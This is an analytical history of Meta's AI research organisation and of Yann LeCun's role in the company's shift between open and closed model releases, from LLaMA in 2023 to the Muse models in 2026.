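FAIR and GenAI did not merge in 2024, although several outlets called the change a merger. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, wrote that Meta was combining the two divisions into one group, and compared this to Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind. But FAIR and GenAI kept their own leaders and names, and Zuckerberg described the move as "taking our two main research labs and bringing them adjacent." FAIR remained a separate unit when Meta split GenAI more than a year later.

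Kahn's claim about the audience for the announcement had better support. Zuckerberg said publicly that day that Meta was now aiming for general intelligence, and he told The Verge that the best researchers want ambitious problems. Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI work until 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble".

Pineau defended the move later that year, telling Goldman that it made sense to put FAIR "close to the family of app products." She added that even before the change, her laboratory's research had often reached products within a few months. She was an executive discussing her own employer's decision, and her second point somewhat weakens the first, because it suggests that the old arrangement had worked well enough.

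### Llama 3 and FAIR's other road

GenAI went on building Llama. Meta started the main training run for Llama 3 in January 2024, released two smaller models in April, and in July released one with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the largest model took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, or about 43 times as many as the largest Llama 2. Scialom told Latent Space that the team made the model that large because it wanted the best model, a reason he called "super simple".

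The team used Llama 2 to sort Llama 3's training text by quality and subject, and to generate answers for fine-tuning. Scialom said that Llama 3's fine-tuning used essentially no answers written by people. GenAI also gave Llama 3 a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, four times Llama 2's, so that each token covers more text.

FAIR had a different approach to general intelligence, which it called advanced machine intelligence (AMI). According to LeCun, as reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Pineau led this work and Zuckerberg and Bosworth supported it. LeCun's own research was on world models, systems that learn from video and other data how the physical world behaves and use this to plan. This research produced V-JEPA, an architecture he created at Meta. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. So in 2024 Meta had one group, GenAI, scaling up language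 models as its main route to AGI, while LeCun, the most famous scientist at FAIR, thought they would never get there.

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarised a Financial Times interview in which LeCun complained that FAIR had "really cool stuff" but the product teams had chosen only safe and proven ideas. Llama 3 gives this some support. It was a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, when some developers were already using a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model each time. Asked why, Scialom said his team had not yet explored that option much. But LeCun's complaint was that GenAI neglected FAIR's ideas, and this shows only that it was cautious in its own designs. He gave no example in the parts of the interview that The Decoder reported, and he was leaving to start a company based on the kind of research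 he said Meta had passed over. Pineau's remark about research reaching products also counts against his complaint, although she was talking about Meta's products in general and he was talking about its language models.

A critic told Fortune (2025) that Meta had no leaders who were good at connecting research with products, and that FAIR had long been free to pursue esoteric work without anyone challenging it.

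### The end of GenAI

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed developers, who suspected Meta of inflating its test results. LeCun later said the team had "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different tests. He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization."

Meta broke up the group in two steps. In May, Cox divided it into an AI products team under Connor Hayes and a unit called AGI Foundations under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, which took over the Llama models. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that no executives were leaving and that the aim was to speed up development. FAIR stayed separate but lost a multimedia team to AGI Foundations. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg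 reorganised all of Meta's AI work around "superintelligence" in June. He put Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data company Scale AI, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR.

By then Rob Fergus, one of FAIR's founders, had returned from Google DeepMind to replace Pineau as its head, after she announced her departure in April. LeCun says that Zuckerberg created the TBD Lab for frontier models to bridge FAIR and the Llama organisation, and that FAIR was then drawn into its short-term goals. In 2026 Wang's organisation produced Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Meta's most credible model yet.

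In June 2026, Meta's new vice-president of AI research was Dawn Song. Pineau had held the same title while running FAIR. In its headline, *The goal is not to replace humans* (Hale, 2026) gave Song's view that the next frontier is "economically valuable" AI agents.

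## How much did Yann LeCun shape Meta's open releases?

LeCun wrote none of the Llama papers, and he had stopped managing FAIR long before Meta built the models. But he had access to Zuckerberg and had been arguing for openness for years. Quartz reported that when people on X suggested in July 2025 that he should be running Meta's superintelligence effort, he replied, "I lead with ideas," and said he was no good at operational work.

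### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun's oldest argument for openness was that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas, which he recalled telling Zuckerberg in 2013. Applied to language models, the argument was that Meta would catch up with OpenAI sooner if it gave its models away, because outside researchers and developers would improve them and Meta could use the improvements. In May 2023 VentureBeat quoted him as saying that "the platform that will win will be the open one" and that the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI was a "huge mistake."

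David Evan Harris, a critic and former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, acknowledged in Nover's *Why Meta opened up* that openness gets outsiders to make a model better and more efficient, though he called this "free labor for Meta." The argument is strongest for a company that is behind, as Meta was in 2023, because a company with the best model has more to lose by sharing it.

LeCun also had a political argument for open models. He wrote on LinkedIn in 2024 that they allow "more diversity in languages, cultures, value systems" among AI assistants. He expanded on this argument at the VivaTech conference in 2026, according to French Tech Journal. He expects people to get their information through AI assistants, and thinks every model has biases, as every newspaper does. He therefore argues that a democracy needs many different assistants, which people can build from open models.

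LeCun thought the danger of misuse lay in spreading harmful material, since nobody can prevent people from creating it. This argument is reasonable for misinformation, which does harm only when people see it, but weaker for malware, which can do damage even if nobody posts it on social media.

### LLaMA: a limited release

About six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, LeCun flew to California for a routine management meeting. The New York Times reported that he told Zuckerberg in the lunch queue that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and also work on an assistant that could do things on the internet for its users. He warned that websites like Facebook and Instagram could become extinct. At dinner, Zuckerberg told LeCun he had been thinking about this, "and I think you're right."

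The newspaper's source was a person familiar with the exchange, who may have heard about it from either man. LeCun's reported advice was about what to build. The article adds that he "had always argued" for open source but does not say he raised the subject that day. In January 2024, Nover simplified this account, writing that LeCun proposed opening the model and Zuckerberg agreed.

The Paris researchers wanted to release LLaMA, then called Genesis, openly. When they asked for permission, Meta's legal and policy teams objected. Five people told the New York Times about these discussions, so this part of the story is better supported than the conversation in the lunch queue.

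The objectors reminded Zuckerberg of the years of criticism over hate speech and misinformation that followed the 2016 election. They argued that Meta would take the blame if someone used the model to do harm. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that an open approach could draw more scrutiny from regulators who were already pursuing the company. Zuckerberg announced his decision at the late January meeting on the reorganisation, and Meta released the model the following month.

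The terms were a compromise, and LeCun did not get a fully open release. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta did not license them for commercial use. Asked on X why Meta had been so cautious, LeCun blamed the reaction to Galactica, when "people threw vitriol at our face." Pineau, who headed LeCun's own laboratory, FAIR, defended the restriction on its merits. She told VentureBeat in April 2023 that the right level of access depends on how much harm a model could do, and that many people would have liked LLaMA to be completely open, but "I don't think that's the responsible thing to do today."

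Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Then someone posted the weights on 4chan, an online message board. The New York Times says this happened within days of the release, while Goldman says it happened within weeks. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files but could not stop the files from spreading. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later said the attempt to keep the model private "felt a bit like Swiss cheese."

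On 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg about the release. They warned that people could use LLaMA for fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations, and compared Meta unfavourably with OpenAI. Nover quotes their complaint that Meta had given bad actors a powerful tool "without much discernable forethought, preparation, or safeguards." The restricted licence had not prevented the political trouble that Newstead predicted.

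### Llama 2: an open release with conditions

Six weeks after that letter, Meta released Llama 2 "free for research and commercial use."

In Goldman's account, after LLaMA leaked, developers who had tried it wrote to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and LeCun asking for an open version. A law firm, for example, could fine-tune such a model for its own work and own the result, and a health care company could check that its handling of data complied with privacy law. LeCun recalled people telling him that the model could create an entire industry, "like a new internet." The messages led to weekly calls in which Meta's leaders debated whether to open the next model.

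Some executives feared misuse and its legal consequences, for instance if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Revenue was also a concern, because customers who get used to a free product may never pay for it. Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, recalled that Zuckerberg spoke to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle."

LeCun has described the end of the debate more than once. In 2024 he told Goldman that Zuckerberg said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." At VivaTech in 2026 he quoted Zuckerberg as saying, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Differences in wording are unsurprising after three years, but the accounts also differ on who LeCun's allies were. Goldman names LeCun and Pineau as the advocates of release, and mentions Bosworth only as someone who received messages from developers. In the 2026 version, LeCun and Bosworth argued "vehemently" for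 it. Both versions could be true if all three were in favour. Pineau would then have changed her position since April, or decided that Llama 2 was a different case.

LeCun wrote on X in November 2025 that he had pushed for Llama 2's open release. He did not claim to have pushed for LLaMA's, so he took less credit than Nover had given him. In both of his longer accounts, he said Zuckerberg made the decision. Al-Dahle's recollection independently supports the claim that Zuckerberg heard conflicting views from Meta's leaders before deciding, but the story of how Zuckerberg announced his choice comes from LeCun.

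The Llama 2 licence had two unusual conditions, described on the day of the release in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023). Under the first, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a licence. This affected very few companies, but some were Meta's direct competitors. Snapchat had reached 750 million users that year, and one forecast gave TikTok 834 million. The second condition prohibited using Llama 2 to improve any other large language model.

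### Demand, habit and business

LeCun favoured openness in both February and July 2023. Meta's policy changed between those dates, so his opinion alone can't explain the change. The leak is a better explanation, because it showed Meta how many developers wanted the weights and that a restricted release might not stay restricted. By July, Meta had also red-teamed Llama 2 and fine-tuned a version for safety, so it could answer some of the objections. LeCun contributed by arguing for release in meetings where other executives argued against it.

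LeCun's largest influence on Llama may have been the habits of openness he shaped as FAIR's first director, although this is harder to trace than a conversation with Zuckerberg. The laboratory had published its work for a decade and had given away PyTorch, so it was natural for the Paris team to want to release Genesis. But Facebook was already releasing its platform software when LeCun arrived. FAIR's practice also did not determine whether Meta would allow commercial use, since Meta had offered OPT-175B for non-commercial research only.

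Zuckerberg gave his own reasons in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward." One was that Meta had to be sure of always having the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem." Goldman connects this with Zuckerberg's long frustration at the rules Apple and Google impose on Meta's apps. If developers everywhere built on Llama, Meta would not have to depend on a rival's model.

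Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so they would lose customers if they gave the weights away. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue." Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought Zuckerberg was giving away what other companies wanted to sell so that one or two of them could not control all access to AI. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, still found the strategy "hard to justify" in purely economic terms.

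Some of Zuckerberg's letter sounds like LeCun, including the hope that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But Zuckerberg published the letter a year after the Llama 2 decision, when he was trying to win developers over, so it is imperfect evidence of what he was thinking in 2023.

The Llama 2 licence is better evidence, because Meta wrote it at the time. It bars developers from using Llama 2 to improve other models. LeCun's arguments give no reason for this ban, which slows outsiders down if they make progress faster by sharing. The ban makes sense for a company that wants developers to use its model but does not want to help its competitors. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Robison that Meta wanted to be "the default provider" and to make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on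 price.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Critics objected that Meta could not undo an open release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't cut off those who misuse the model. Users can also fine-tune it to remove its safety training, a risk that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned. Takedown requests had already done little to stop the leaked LLaMA weights from spreading.

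Licence conditions don't solve this problem. Harris told Nover that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement," which may deter Google or TikTok but is unlikely to worry a criminal or a foreign government. He called an open language model a "dream tool" for people who want to deceive voters. Goldman cites a November 2024 Reuters report that China's army had built military AI applications on an early version of Llama. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg, told Goldman that he did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions," though he did not oppose open models in general.

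Zuckerberg and his allies replied that closed models are the greater risk. He made the argument most fully in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. Criminals may have the same model as defenders, he argued, but defenders will have more compute and sometimes a better model. If this is right, society can tolerate some misuse without recalling models.

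The reply is more convincing for cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before an attacker reaches them. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg admitted that there were few precedents for judging the risk. He proposed that developers should adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge." They could do so for later models, but anyone who already had an earlier model's weights could keep using them.

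### Openness as LeCun's influence fell

In June 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed, the New York Times cited two unnamed people as saying that executives in Meta's AI division had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was "fully committed to developing Llama" and planned several more releases that year, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*.

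Zuckerberg's tone had changed by the end of July. He wrote in a public letter, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source."

FAIR also became less free to publish. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, The Information cited six people familiar with the matter in reporting that the laboratory's projects now needed stricter internal review before release. The Information also reported that LeCun considered resigning in September, partly because Meta had made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun later confirmed part of this at VivaTech, where he said he left because of pressure on FAIR to serve short-term goals and talk of restricting publications.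 He said he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His new company, AMI, builds world models and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round.

Meta's next major language model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Griffin and Wagner (2026) wrote in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Meta had begun to favour proprietary models that it could charge people to use. This weakened one of the reasons for open releases in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, which was that Meta would not lose revenue by giving its models away because it did not sell access to them.

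Meta began its return to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. It was Meta's first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta had trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models."

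A much larger one followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. It is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). By then, Meta had already launched two models more advanced than this one, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

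| Muse model | Weights in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Open since 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with limits on commercial use |
| Muse Glimmer (August) | Open, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full (October) | Closed |

In early September, Meta had not decided whether to open version 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. By October, Wang was saying that Meta usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta had released the weights of even its largest Llama models, including the one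 with 405 billion parameters.

Meta had a safety reason to keep Muse Wonder closed. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reported that the company could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse from Muse Wonder Full if it ran without safeguards. Some of those safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone running open weights on their own machines could leave them out.

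Release decisions have also become more formal since Zuckerberg settled the Llama 2 debate himself. In his August essay, he gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them.

The timing of these changes doesn't closely match LeCun's departure. Zuckerberg announced his more cautious policy in July 2025, when LeCun was still chief AI scientist, and Meta resumed open releases nine months after LeCun told Zuckerberg he was leaving. LeCun's presence was therefore not enough to keep Meta's best models open, and Meta could release others without him. Between the releases of Llama 2 and Muse Spark, Meta also replaced the leaders of its AI work, lost ground with Llama 4 and decided to charge for its models. Any of these could have made it less open even if LeCun had stayed. The dates also don't show whether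 Zuckerberg would have released Llama 2 in 2023 if LeCun had not been arguing for it every week.
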